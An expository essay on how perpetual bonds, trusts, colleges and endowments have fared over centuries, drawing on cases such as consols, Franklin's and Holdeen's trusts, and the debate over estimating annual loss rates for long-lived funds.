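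As a legal claim, the consol did as well as any asset could. The government paid interest for more than 260 years, through the Napoleonic Wars and two world wars, and then returned the principal. But British prices rose about 200-fold over the same period, so the £100 an owner received in 2015 bought what 50 pence had bought in the 1750s. The yearly interest had also fallen from £3 to £2.50. Together with inflation, this reduced the buying power of the income by 99.6%, an average loss of 2.1% a year.

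The losses were very uneven over time. In 1914 the income still bought a little under half of what it had bought at the start. Over the next century prices rose about a hundredfold, or 4.7% a year. An owner who sold early did no better. A consol that sold for about £113 in the late 1890s fetched about £15 at the end of 1974, when £15 bought roughly what £1.25 had bought in the 1890s.

### French rentes

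Rentes were the French equivalent of consols, and for centuries the monarchy had sold them to families, hospitals and religious houses. The revolutionary government at first promised to honour them, but it paid the interest in assignats, a land-backed paper money that was almost worthless by 1796.

In September 1797 the French government wrote off two-thirds of its debt. In exchange, owners received vouchers that they could use to buy confiscated land, but these soon lost nearly all their value. The government entered the remaining third in a public register as a permanent obligation, though it paid even the interest on that third largely in paper until 1800, when Napoleon's government began to pay in coin. In 1799 the surviving bonds, called rentes, sold for barely a tenth of their face value, so anyone who had to sell then lost far more than two-thirds. By 1807 the price was above 80% of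 face value.

Later French governments did not repeat the write-down. Napoleon fell, three more monarchs lost their thrones, and Prussia defeated France in 1870–71, but the state kept paying. It reduced the interest several times, as Goschen did in Britain, by letting owners choose between a lower rate and repayment.

Inflation later hurt holders of French rentes more than the write-down of 1797, which cost them 67% of their investment. French prices rose about a hundredfold between 1913 and 1950, so the fixed income of an investor who held rentes through both world wars lost 99% of its buying power, although the government did not default in that period.

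### Russian bonds

Before the First World War, Russia borrowed heavily abroad, above all from small French savers. Perhaps a million and a half people in France owned Russian bonds by 1914. French banks earned commissions on the bonds they sold, and the French government encouraged the sales because it wanted Russia as an ally against Germany.

The Bolsheviks repudiated all of Russia's government debt in February 1918. Graf von Luckner and colleagues put the foreign part at $23.9 billion in 2020 dollars, the largest of the ten total repudiations. Bondholders kept their certificates for decades. Soviet law had cancelled their claims, but other countries did not accept that a government could do this, so whether a claim had survived depended on the court.

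The Soviet Union reached a settlement with British creditors in 1986, and Russia reached one with French creditors in 1997, but about 87% of the debt remains unpaid. Even if Russia had repaid all the principal in 1997, the delay since 1918 would have reduced its value to about 2% of the original, at a discount rate of 5%.

Here the borrower repudiated its debt before inflation could erode the debt's value. Small savers lost more than they had to because many had put much of their wealth into this one borrower's bonds, on the advice of their own banks and newspapers. A portfolio spread evenly over twenty countries would have lost 5% from the same repudiation.

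### The Dutch water bond

The Lekdijk Bovendams, a Dutch water authority, sold a perpetual bond in 1648 to raise money for a dike on the river Lek. Yale finance professors Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst describe how records of interest payments gradually covered its wide vellum margins. Yale's rare-book library bought the bond in 2003 for €24,000, according to Business Insider's *Yale is about to collect interest on a bond from 1648*.

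In 2015 a curator collected €136.20 in interest on the bond for the previous twelve years, or €11.35 a year (*Yale's Dutch water bond*, 2015). The annual amount equals 25 old guilders, or 2.5% of the original 1,000. The bond paid 5% at first, but the authority that issued it cut the rate in the 18th century. In September 2024 the authority's successor also paid 2.5% interest on two of its other bonds, from 1638 and 1765 (Euronext, 2024).

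In the middle of the 17th century a Dutch labourer earned about a guilder a day, so the original 50 guilders a year would have hired him for about fifty days. In 2015, €11.35 bought a little over an hour of work at the Dutch minimum wage. Inflation and the halved interest rate explain part of that decline. The rest is dilution, because wages rose much faster than prices as the economy grew. Yale paid €24,000 for the bond because it is a historical curiosity, so the price is not evidence that old bonds hold their value.

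The legal claim may have lasted so long because the authority behind it has survived. The authority dates from 1323 and, after a merger, still looks after the dikes, according to The E-Sylum's *1648 Perpetual Dutch Bond Still Pays Interest* (2023). *A living artifact from the Dutch Golden Age* reports Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst's view that the water boards' relative financial autonomy protected them. A water board could raise its own levies from local landowners, who would be flooded if nobody lent it money for repairs. The view also fits what happened to the Dutch national debt, on which Napoleon cut the interest to a third when he annexed the country in 1810.

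Still, this bond became famous because it survived. Rouwenhorst calls an unbroken record of payment very rare, and nobody has counted how many similar bonds from the 1640s defaulted.

### Germany in 1923

The German government paid for the First World War mainly by borrowing from its own citizens, and after the war it printed money to cover its deficits. Prices rose slowly at first, but eventually they were rising by the hour. In November 1923 a new currency replaced the old at a rate of one new mark for a trillion old ones. The government's war debt of 154 billion marks, large enough to cripple it in 1919, was then worth about 15 pfennigs in the new currency.

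The government had not repudiated anything. German courts held that one mark was equal to any other, so a borrower could pay off a mortgage from 1913 with the price of a loaf of bread. The supreme court abandoned this rule at the end of November 1923, and two laws of 1925 restored part of what creditors had lost:

| Claim | Share of the original gold value restored |
|---|---|
| Mortgages | 25% |
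| Company bonds | 15% |
| Government bonds bought after June 1920 | 2.5% |
| Government bonds held since before July 1920 | Up to 12.5%, by yearly draws spread over thirty years |

These figures understate the damage, because mortgage lenders had to wait until 1932 for their principal and many people had sold their bonds for food before the law passed.

Endowments did particularly badly because the rules had steered them towards the investments that seemed safest. German law classed certain investments, mainly government bonds and mortgages on good land, as suitable for the property of orphans, and charitable foundations usually held the same things. A foundation that had held 100,000 marks in government bonds since 1910 could expect to receive at most 12,500, over thirty years. Many small foundations could no longer pay for anything, and town governments merged what was left of them. Foundations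 that owned forests, farms or businesses kept much more of their wealth.

Holding several kinds of bond gave no protection, because government debt, city debt, mortgages and savings accounts were all promises to pay marks and lost their value together.

Savers lost most of their money again within a generation. The currency reform of 1948 left savings accounts with 6.5% of their face value in new money. An account from 1913 that was worth 12.5% of its original face value after the first inflation was worth 0.8% after the 1948 reform.

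Economists have identified more than fifty hyperinflations. All but one, the collapse of the assignats in 1795–96, took place after 1900, when governments no longer had to back their money with metal. Data from before 1914 therefore make money claims look safer than they are.

### English charities that bought consols

English trustees made much the same choice as the German foundations, but more slowly and with a milder result. In *Tracking the growth of government securities investing in early modern England* (2020), Carole Shammas studied charities' investments using the 19th-century charity commissioners' reports, which Jordan also relied on. She found that donors and trustees shifted dramatically in the middle of the 18th century from real estate and rent-charges to government annuities, mainly the 3% consols.

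The law encouraged charities to hold consols rather than land. An Act of 1736 made it impossible to leave land to most charities by will, and the Court of Chancery treated consols as the proper investment for trustees who had no other instructions. Consols were also more practical, because trustees only had to collect the interest. A charity that owned a farm had to find tenants and repair barns, and its trustees could let the land cheaply to their friends, as happened at Aylesbury.

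For charities that had lived on rent-charges, the change to consols cost little at first, since both paid a fixed sum. Trustees no longer had to chase a landowner's heirs for payment. But the government could reduce the interest on consols, as it did in 1888, whereas a rent-charge stayed the same for ever.

A charity that gave up land for consols would have done much worse than one that kept its land. Suppose a charity had £1,000 to invest in 1760. In consols at face value, it would have received £30 a year at first, £25 a year from 1903, and its £1,000 back in 2015. If good farmland cost about £25 an acre in 1760, the same money would have bought 40 acres. English farmland sold for around £8,000 an acre in 2015, so the land would have been worth about £320,000. Prices had risen nearly 200-fold, so the land would have gained value in real terms, while the consols would have lost over 99%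 of theirs.

The comparison somewhat favors land because it assumes the charity kept its fields for 255 years. Some trustees would have lost them to a bad lease or a dishonest steward. But a charity that lost 99% of its land would still have had more than £3,000.

Velde explains that Queen Anne's Bounty, a corporation founded in 1704 to help poor clergy, made grants of £200 that parishes were supposed to spend on land. Suitable plots at that price were hard to find. Between 1714 and 1793 the Bounty awarded an average of 74 grants a year, but parishes used an average of only 43 a year to buy land. The Bounty held the rest in government debt and paid the parishes interest until they found a plot. By 1793 more than 2,000 grants were still unspent on land. A parish that had bought land owned an asset whose rent could rise with prices, while one that was still looking had a fixed claim on £200.

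The Bounty's bishops had reason to prefer government debt to company shares. In 1720 their treasurer exchanged some of the Bounty's government debt for shares in the South Sea Company, a trading company whose share price was rising fast. By April 1723 the shares were worth £14,321, while the securities he had given up would have been worth £27,887. After that the Bounty avoided company shares, and in 1778 it began putting new money into consols.

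For well over a century this caution worked reasonably well. Trustees who looked back in 1900 would have seen no default and no lasting rise in prices since their grandparents' time. They had removed the dangers that had ruined earlier charities, such as theft and neglect, but had exposed their funds to lasting inflation, which British bondholders had not yet experienced. Parliament did not give trustees a general power to buy company shares until 1961, and then only with half of the fund.

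### Why governments pay

A lender usually cannot seize a government's property, but a government that expects to borrow again has a reason to repay its lenders at least in part. In 1989 the economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff described sovereign debt as a bargain that both sides keep renegotiating. Graf von Luckner and colleagues think their data support this view, since total repudiation makes up only about 3% of the cases.

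The exceptions support the argument. Lenin did not expect to need French savers, and for decades his successors did not try to sell bonds in London or Paris. The Soviet Union settled with its British creditors in 1986 and was selling bonds to western investors again two years later. China settled with British holders of its old bonds in 1987, when it was also returning to foreign markets. Russia agreed terms with France at about the time of its first international bond issue since the Soviet Union broke up.

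Germany treated its lenders according to how much it needed them. In October 1924 it raised a large loan abroad on terms tied to gold and gave the new lenders a first claim on certain taxes. The citizens who had financed the war did not yet know whether they would get anything.

This limits how far the bond record applies to other property. Default rates and haircuts come from borrowers who mostly wanted another loan, which lenders could refuse. The landlords of Taiwan and the monks of Tudor England had no comparable power. The governments that took their land needed nothing more from them, and the owners lost far more than 46%.

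## Trusts and colleges founded to last for ever

Lenders can refuse another loan to a government that breaks its promises, but someone who leaves money to a trust for ever has no such hold over the people who will control it after his death. He depends on courts to enforce his instructions, and courts and legislatures have long refused to enforce some of them.

### How the law limits the dead

In 1736 Parliament extended the mortmain laws to stop dying people from disinheriting their families in favour of charity. A donor could still give land to a charity, but only by a deed signed at least twelve months before his death and registered in Chancery. Parliament exempted the Oxford and Cambridge colleges. It relaxed the rules in 1891 and repealed what was left of the mortmain laws in 1960.

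Private owners faced a different limit, the rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from 1682. It restricts gifts whose recipients are still uncertain, such as a gift to grandchildren not yet born. Such a gift is valid only if the uncertainty must end no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift took effect.

Suppose a landowner dies in 1800 and leaves his farm to his son Tom for life, and then to the first of Tom's children to reach 21. Tom is alive in 1800 and cannot have children after his death (the law makes an allowance for pregnancy), so any child who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of Tom's death, and the gift is valid. If the will says 25 instead of 21, the gift to the grandchild is void, because Tom might have a child in 1839 and die in 1840, and that child would turn 25 only in 1864, 24 years after Tom's death. Under the traditional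 rule, the possibility of such a late heir makes the gift void from 1800, even if Tom in fact has a daughter in 1801 and lives to see her turn 25.

A founder could stretch the period to about a century by choosing healthy babies as the people whose lifespans were used to calculate it. Many legislatures have since replaced the calculation with a fixed term, which is 125 years for new English trusts.

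Charities largely escape this rule. Brody explains in *Charitable Endowments and the Democratization of Dynasty* (1997) that a charitable trust may last for ever, and that the question of duration does not arise for a gift to a charitable corporation, because the corporation owns the property outright from the start.

Topham's *The Rule Against Accumulation* distinguishes the perpetuities rule, which governs how long an owner can tie up land, from the accumulation rule, which governs how long income can build up at compound interest with nobody enjoying it. American courts generally let charities accumulate income for as long as seems reasonable given the trust's purpose.

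Because a charity can last for ever, its purpose may become impossible. Courts can then redirect the money to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy-près, from the French for "as near as possible". Francis Jackson of Boston died in 1861 and left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery. Slavery was abolished while his relatives were still fighting the will, and in 1867 a Massachusetts court gave the money to a group that educated freed people. According to Brody, courts usually change as little as they can, and they have not traditionally redirected money merely because its purpose has become a poor use of it.

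### Perpetual family trusts in the United States

American states have been dismantling the perpetuities rule for private trusts. *From Here to Eternity* (2011) traces the movement to a tax that Congress introduced in 1986 on wealth that skips a generation, as when a grandparent leaves money to a grandchild. Each donor could exempt a fixed sum, which stayed free of tax on transfers between generations for as long as it remained in the trust. Wealthy families therefore wanted trusts that lasted longer, and states competed for the business of running them.

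In May 2025 Minnesota raised its limit on how long a trust can run from 90 years to 500, according to Mercer Advisors' *What changed with Minnesota's dynasty trust law in 2025?* The law firm Gislason's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota* counts more than 30 other states that already allowed trusts to run for over 90 years. Texas allows 300 years, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* (2026), and South Dakota has no limit. California still has the Uniform Statutory Rule, which gives most private interests 90 years to become definite (Micheli, *Uniform Rule Against Perpetuities*, 2026).

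Some of these new trusts may not be as safe as their founders think. *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* points out that nine state constitutions forbid "perpetuities", yet five of those states have statutes that allow perpetual trusts. Hardly any trust founded in response to the 1986 tax is more than 40 years old, so it is too early to know how long such trusts last.

For longer histories we have to rely on famous cases. These can show how a fund survived or what went wrong, but we can't estimate a rate of loss from them because of survivorship bias. The forum post *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* quotes a passage that calls Benjamin Franklin's funds a partial success and Holdeen's a comical failure, and says there have been too few such attempts to draw firm conclusions.

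### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, died in 1797. He left his wife and children about £100,000 and put the rest, some £600,000 and several landed estates, into a trust that would pay nobody for decades. The trustees had to reinvest all the income in land until every male descendant alive at his death had died. The fund would then go to the senior male heirs of his three sons.

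The family sued, but the House of Lords upheld the will in 1805. It was just within the perpetuities rule because the waiting period ended with the lives of people who already existed. Parliament had already passed the Accumulations Act in 1800 to stop anyone from copying the will, after forecasts that one family would end up with many millions alarmed politicians. Topham notes that until then a founder could accumulate income for as long as the perpetuities rule allowed. The Act cut this to one of a few short periods, such as the founder's lifetime or the 21 years after his death.

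The last of the descendants died in 1856. By then, £600,000 would have grown to about £3.4 million at 3% a year, or about £6 million at 4%. By the traditional account, the fund was worth little more than at the start, because lawsuits and poor management had used up the growth. After another dispute, which reached the House of Lords in 1859, two great-grandsons divided the fund. One of them used his share to build Brodsworth Hall in Yorkshire.

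Careful drafting protected the trust from the courts, but Thellusson's children and grandchildren went without 59 years of income for very little. In 2010 England abolished the limit on how long new private trusts could accumulate income, so a family can now do roughly what Thellusson did. It kept a 21-year limit for charities.

### Benjamin Franklin's two funds

Franklin died in April 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia, where he made his career. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship, and each borrower would repay a tenth of his loan every year. After a century, each city would spend £100,000 on public works and keep lending the rest. After two centuries, each city and its state would divide the fund.

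Franklin worked out the sums in his will. The table converts them at about $4.44 to the pound, the rate in his day.

| | Franklin's forecast for each fund | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | £131,000 ($580,000) | About $390,000 | About $90,000 |
| After 200 years | £4,061,000 ($18 million) | About $4.5 million | About $2 million |

Boston's fund grew by 4.6% a year in its first century. Franklin had assumed 5%, and this small difference left the fund a third smaller than he had forecast. Philadelphia's grew by about 3% a year. Franklin had assumed that every coin would always be out on loan, that every borrower would repay and that running the fund would cost nothing.

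He had also assumed that young craftsmen would always need small loans to open workshops, but factories replaced many of these craftsmen in the 19th century. Boston's managers moved most of the idle money into an account with an insurance company, where it earned steady interest. Philadelphia's managers kept lending for longer and lost money to borrowers who didn't repay. Brody reports that the trustees repeatedly went back to court to change restrictions that kept the funds unproductive.

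Boston spent most of what Franklin's bequest had grown to after its first century on a trade school, which opened in 1908 with the help of a matching gift from Andrew Carnegie and still exists. If the city held back the fraction that Franklin specified, the remainder grew by about 4% a year until 1990. American prices ended the first century close to where they began but rose about fourteenfold over the second, so the remainder's buying power rose only about three and a half times.

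The funds probably survived in part because they were small. Two gifts of £1,000 were not worth a change in the law, and each had a city government as its trustee and Franklin's famous name attached. But they lost almost everything specific to his plan. By the time the money was paid out, it had been generations since anyone used it as he described.

### Jonathan Holdeen's thousand-year trusts

Holdeen, a New York lawyer, thought governments could replace taxes with what he called cumulative endowments, funds that would grow until their income paid for everything. From 1936 on, he set up trusts with terms of 500 to 1,000 years. One of them, for Hartwick College in the Catskills, would mature in 2936. The Dish's *The Magic Of Compound Interest* (2011) quotes a 1961 New York Times warning that the Hartwick trust "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure".

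His 1945 trust for Pennsylvania ran for 500 years. A Unitarian association would receive 1/500 of the income for each year that had passed since July 1944, and the trustees would reinvest the rest. The Unitarians would therefore get a tenth of the income after 50 years and half of it after 250, and in 2444 Pennsylvania would receive the whole fund. With a steady return of r a year, the fraction reinvested falls evenly from one to zero and averages a half, so that

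fund after 500 years = starting sum × exp(250r)

At 4%, each dollar would become about $22,000. Holdeen also set up a 1,000-year version, for which the exponent is 500r and each dollar would become about $485 million. In that version, $1 million would grow to several times the world's current annual output.

Holdeen expected trouble in the courts, so he chose Pennsylvania, where he thought the judges would be the most sympathetic. He also added a clause that gave the Unitarians any income the trustees could not lawfully accumulate. The clause first mattered in a tax case. The government argued that the 1945 trust, which had paid the Unitarians $13.10 that year, was void and that its income was therefore Holdeen's own. In *Holdeen v. Ratterree* (1961), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. It reasoned that a gift to one charity followed by a gift to another does not break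 the perpetuities rule, and that the fallback clause limited accumulation to what the law permitted.

Three years later, a ruling on another man's trust decided what would happen to Holdeen's. A Pennsylvanian named James had left about $50,000 in trust for the Freemasons, with much of the income to accumulate for 400 years. The Masons asked to receive the income every year instead, and the state's attorney general supported them. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1964) agreed, finding that the accumulation was unreasonable and served no charitable purpose.

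Holdeen died in 1967. By then or soon after, his five trusts for Pennsylvania had grown from fairly modest sums to more than $12 million, by one estimate. His son and daughter, who were the trustees, asked a court whether the plan was legal. In *Trust of Holdeen* (1979), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania followed the James case and held that the accumulation had been void from the day he created the trusts. Even the trustees did not argue that it should run its full term. Pennsylvania asked for the income already accumulated, but the fallback clause gave that and all future income to the Unitarians.

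So the principal remained in trust, and Holdeen's second choice of charity benefited greatly. But the trusts no longer grew, which had been the purpose of his plan. Plans like his are vulnerable because someone alive today will nearly always prefer to have the income now, and the people who would benefit in 2444 cannot go to court to protect their share.

### The Oxford and Cambridge colleges

William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, and Henry VI founded King's College, Cambridge, in 1441. Henry VIII founded both Trinity College, Cambridge, and Christ Church, Oxford, in 1546. All four still own land.

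The colleges had narrow escapes. Edward IV deposed Henry VI in 1461 and took back much of the land that Henry had given to King's. Christ Church began as Cardinal Wolsey's college, which the Crown took over when he fell from power. Trinity absorbed two older colleges, Michaelhouse and King's Hall, which a list of survivors would leave out. Henry VIII could have taken the rest under the chantries Act of 1545, which also covered colleges. He had them surveyed, decided that they lived on very little, and founded Christ Church and Trinity instead. The colleges' usefulness to the Church and the Crown probably protected them more than the law did.

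Their legal form also helped, because a college is a corporation and its land did not need new trustees each time the old ones died. Brody writes that the founder of an English charitable corporation appointed a visitor, an outsider who settled its internal disputes. The visitor's decisions could not be appealed to the ordinary courts, which made the process quick and cheap. This arrangement could also hide neglect, and a charity commissioner complained in 1835 that many visitors never looked into the charities in their care.

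An Act of 1576 gave the colleges some protection from inflation. On new leases they had to take at least a third of the rent in wheat and malt, or in cash at the current market price. By the 1770s this third commonly brought in nearly twice as much as the two-thirds fixed in money, so it had grown about fourfold while the rest had not changed. The English almshouses that depended on fixed rent-charges had no such protection.

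For a long time the colleges could not sell the land their founders had given them, and they let much of it cheaply in return for a lump sum whenever a tenant renewed. From the late 1850s, Parliament allowed them to sell land, buy other property and charge market rents. Chambers, Spaenjers and Steiner (2021), in *The Rate of Return on Real Estate*, used the account books of these four colleges to measure how well their property did between 1901 and 1983. They collected more than 50,000 yearly rent records and matched nearly 1,800 of them to purchases and sales.

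| Type of property | Growth of rent after inflation, per year | Share of rent spent on costs |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | +0.3% | 29% |
| Commercial | −0.3% | 19% |
| Housing | −1.0% | 32% |

After costs and inflation, farmland returned about 4.5% a year, housing 2.3%, and commercial property something in between. Nearly all of this came from rent. If a college had spent its rents, its farms would have kept roughly the same buying power over the 82 years, but its houses would have lost more than half of theirs. Britain's economy grew about fourfold in that time, so even the farms' rent fell by about two-thirds as a share of national income.

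Individual properties were also riskier than the averages suggest. In any given year, the chance that a property's net income would fall by 10% or more was greater than one in five. Large colleges could absorb these losses because they owned hundreds of properties and could pay professional agents to manage them.

The freedom to sell let them adapt. In 1901 King's and Trinity got more than three-quarters of their rent from farms, but by the 1980s commercial property had become the most important type for both. Trinity was also lucky. In 1933 it bought farmland beside the small port of Felixstowe, which is now Britain's largest container port. Chambers and colleagues picked these four colleges because they were rich in 1900 and kept good archives, so their returns are a poor guide to how the poorest colleges did. The first Hertford College, in Oxford, ran out of money and closed in the early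 19th century.

All four colleges gave up much of what their founders wanted. Wykeham's scholars were supposed to pray for his soul, and King's took only boys from Eton until the 1860s. Parliament opened most posts to people outside the Church of England in 1871, and the colleges admitted women between 1972 and 1980. But they still teach students, so their purpose has drifted less than that of the Haseki Sultan soup kitchen in Jerusalem.

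### The Fan family's charitable estate

In about 1050 the Chinese statesman Fan Zhongyan gave more than 1,000 mu (about 140 acres) of farmland near Suzhou to support his relatives, who then numbered about 90. The rents paid for a daily ration of rice for each person, cloth for winter clothes, and grants for weddings and funerals. The estate lasted some 900 years, until the Communist land reform of the early 1950s.

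Fan's rules gave managers control of the land and tried to keep them independent of powerful relatives. But after he died the rules were hard to enforce against his own family, and some members soon began to abuse the estate. In 1064 one of his sons obtained an imperial order that let local officials punish relatives who broke the rules. The state had reasons to help, since a lineage that fed its widows and orphans spared officials from having to do so, and Fan was a Confucian hero whose estate other families copied.

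War damaged the Fan estate in the 12th century, and the new Ming dynasty confiscated much of its land in the late 14th. Each time, later donors rebuilt it. Most were Fan descendants who had become rich or won high office, and giving land to the estate brought them honour within the family. The Fan estate could raise new capital every few generations, whereas an English trust usually had to make one founder's money last.

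The estate could not keep up the ration for everyone. If the number of relatives had only doubled each century, the original 90 would have become about 46,000 by 1950, and its land never grew nearly that fast. Later managers concentrated on the old and the poor. The estate also depended on a state that approved of lineages, and the land reform ended it, along with thousands of estates that had copied it.

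### When the purpose goes stale

A fund can become too large for its purpose as well as too small. Milton Hershey, the chocolate manufacturer, and his wife founded a school for orphans in Pennsylvania in 1909, and in 1918 he gave it company shares worth $60 million. Adam (2026) recounts in *Foundations can outlive their charitable missions* that orphanages began to go out of favour almost at once. The school originally took only poor white boys who had lost a parent. It began to admit Black boys in 1968, children of single or divorced parents in 1976 and girls in 1977.

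By 2024 the Milton Hershey School trust's endowment had passed $23 billion. The trust spends about $90,000 a year on each of its 2,100 pupils, or $189 million in total. That is 0.8% of the endowment, and the surplus exceeds $850 million a year. Adam blames cy-près, the doctrine courts use to change a charitable trust's purpose, for trapping the money, and says courts apply it haphazardly. The trust got permission in 1963 to spend $50 million on a medical school, but a court refused its 1999 request to spend $25 million on training teachers for children at risk.

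La Verne Noyes, a windmill manufacturer, left $3.5 million in 1919 for scholarships for American soldiers of the First World War and their descendants. He forbade discrimination by race, sex, religion or politics, which was unusually open for the time. But more than a quarter of Americans now have no ancestor who lived in the country before 1945, so his condition shuts most of them out. Courts cannot use cy-près to change the condition, Adam argues, because enough descendants still apply. The scholarships have become more exclusive than Noyes intended, even though their purpose has not drifted.

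Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, ordered his foundation to close within 25 years of his death. It helped build schools for Black children across the segregated South and closed in 1948, 16 years after he died. Anyone who counts every closed foundation as a failure would include his, although it did what he wanted.

Rosenwald's example doesn't show how differently managers act once a founder is no longer watching. Galle tested this in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (2021) using the *Foundation Directory*, which lists larger American foundations and records whether their donors are alive. His data had about 29,000 yearly entries for some 6,200 foundations between 1960 and 1998. Old foundations may differ from young ones for many reasons, so he compared each foundation with itself before and after its last living donor died. Donors die at more or less random times,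 so a sudden change at that point is probably related to the death.

The share of spending on administration rose by about 12%, from a typical 16.5% to 18.5%. Grants as a share of assets fell by about 7%, from 9.1% to 8.5%, and in later years moved towards 5%, the minimum that American law requires of most such foundations. Galle found no clear change in either figure at foundations that went from two living donors to one.

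He concludes that managers run foundations more for their own comfort and security once nobody is watching. The finding on administration is fairly solid, since it held up in a smaller dataset with more financial detail, where the increase was 23%. Grants fell by about as much there as in the larger dataset, but that fall could easily have been chance. The comparison with two-donor foundations is also weaker evidence, because its margin of error is wide enough to include a change as large as the one he found when the last donor died.

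Managers may also have had innocent reasons to behave differently. A donor who ran the foundation for free would need a paid replacement. Many donors also leave their foundation a large bequest, which suddenly increases its assets and makes grants look small in comparison until the managers increase them. Galle's figures on grants do not rule out this explanation.

These changes make a foundation last longer. A typical foundation in his data spends about 1.8% of its assets a year on administration. If that cost rises by 14%, as he estimates, while grants fall by 0.6 percentage points, annual spending falls by almost 0.4% of assets. With the same investment returns, the fund would be nearly 50% larger after a century than if it had kept to the donor's own habits.

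## From survival counts to a yearly rate of loss

Anyone who leaves money to grow for centuries is betting that the fund will earn more each year than it is likely to lose. Robin Hanson described an extreme case. Money that earns 2% a year grows more than 10^100-fold in 12,000 years, so a fund for people living then would look like a bargain even if it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting. Hardly anyone sets up such funds, which Hanson took as a sign that people care little about the distant future. *A Rational Altruist Punch in the Stomach*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set off a long argument about whether history supports the bet.

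Several commenters replied that risk compounds just as money does. A one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting 12,000 years implies a loss rate of ln(1,000)/12,000, or about 0.06% a year. One commenter calculated that the fund would have a 30% chance of lasting at a loss rate of 0.01% a year, but only about a 4 in 10^53 chance at 1% a year.

Another pointed out that the average outcome could still grow. A fund that earns 2% a year and has a 1% chance of total loss each year gains about 0.98% a year on average. Over 12,000 years, however, that average comes almost entirely from a tiny fraction of cases in which the fund would own far more than any economy could produce. Comparing the return with the rate of loss is more useful over a few centuries, because a fund's average value grows only if the return is higher.

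### Gwern's case against long-lived funds

The essayist Gwern argued in the same thread that the rate of loss is much too high. He cited an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations die within a century, which is 4.6% a year. At that rate, a fund would have a 1 in 10^240 chance of lasting 12,000 years. Like the figure for listed companies, the estimate may count mergers and sales in which the owners lost nothing.

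Gwern noted that founders set up many tens of thousands of waqfs, but few survive. The Greco-Roman world was full of endowed temples and hospitals 1,900 years ago, and Gwern knew of none that still exists. India's Buddhist foundations mostly disappeared too. Gwern added that an endowment can last and still fail its founder, since later managers can easily take over one with a loosely worded charter, while a strict charter may keep the money tied to a useless purpose.

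A fund can also shrink without being seized. Wellington Burt, a Michigan timber magnate who died in 1919, left a will that kept most of his fortune from his family until 21 years after his last surviving grandchild had died. Gwern estimates that the fortune shrank from about $400 million to $100 million in constant dollars. That is a loss of 1.5% a year over 92 years, while the US economy was growing fast.

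### Trammell's reply

Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, answered Gwern in a paper on when donors should spend and when they should invest. His main objection was that the waqfs did not fail independently. Suppose that waves of expropriation come at random, with a 0.5% chance each year, and that each wave closes every waqf in the region. The chance that no wave comes in 1,000 years is

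exp(−0.005 × 1,000) ≈ 0.7%

and it is the same for one waqf as for a billion. Trammell imagined splitting a billion-dollar waqf into a billion one-dollar waqfs. An observer who saw them all fail might put the chance of survival below one in a billion, when it had really been 0.7%.

Gwern replied that real waqfs had their own managers, tasks and endowments and were not fragments of one fund, so if a billion of them failed, that would be a valid observation about how durable waqfs are. He accepted that correlation would widen the margin of error, but said "the percentage is what it is". Trammell answered that he had not meant that any waqf had split, only that any number of closures, even with no survivors, is compatible with a fairly low yearly rate of loss.

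The table compares the two views for waqfs that each face a 0.5% yearly risk for 1,000 years.

| Number of waqfs | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives, if they fail independently | Chance that none survives, if one wave closes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 51% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 20,000 | 135 | Practically zero | 99.3% |

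Trammell is right about what a count of failures can prove. The disappearance of all 20,000 waqfs would rule out a yearly loss rate as low as 0.5% if they fail independently, but if they all fail together, it is no stronger evidence than the disappearance of a single waqf.

Gwern's figure of 4.6% a year does not follow even if the waqfs failed completely independently. With 20,000 waqfs over 1,000 years, a loss rate of ln(20,000)/1,000, or about 1% a year, is enough to leave only one survivor on average. With a billion waqfs, the rate is 2.1%. Finding no survivors can set a minimum rate of loss, but that minimum rises very slowly with the number of failures.

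Gwern is right that correlation does not in itself bias the average. If historians could observe many regions over many centuries, the share of waqfs that survived would be a fair estimate of the odds facing a new one. The difficulty is that they have only a few regions and a few waves. Statisticians measure this with an effective number of observations,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of claims and ρ is the correlation between the fates of any two of them. With a correlation of only 0.1, 20,000 waqfs count as about 10 independent ones, and adding millions more would not help.

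English monasteries suffered one general seizure in the 470 years from the Norman Conquest to 1536, or about 0.2% a year. If the true rate were 0.8% a year, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of going 470 years without a seizure. If it were 0.005%, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of a seizure within that time. Any rate between those two fits the evidence reasonably well. The range is this wide even though the Crown closed more than 800 houses, because the closures were all part of one seizure.

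Thousands of waqfs had separate managers but shared the legal rigidity that Kuran blames for their nationalisation, so their losses were not independent.

But Trammell's example leaves out waqfs that failed one at a time, as those in Bursa probably did, at about 1.6% a year. If that risk comes on top of a 0.5% yearly risk of a general seizure, the total is 2.1%, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years falls from 0.7% to less than one in a billion. Gwern's pessimism was justified for the founder of an ordinary cash waqf, though a founder who could avoid the everyday causes of failure would face odds closer to Trammell's.

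### Spreading a fund across several places

One way to avoid everyday failures is to divide the money. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how much this strategy can help anything that can copy itself. Suppose a founder keeps n funds, each with a chance µ of failing in a given year, and the survivors replace any fund that fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that all n fail in the same year is µ^n. Five funds with a 1% risk each would all fail in the same year once in ten billion years on average.

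Even a risk that small makes eventual loss certain if it never falls. Sandberg and Armstrong showed that the number of copies, n, only has to grow with the logarithm of time to leave a real chance of lasting for ever. If n = c × ln(t), the yearly risk µ^n becomes t^(−c × ln(1/µ)). When c × ln(1/µ) is greater than 1, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, so eventual loss is not certain.

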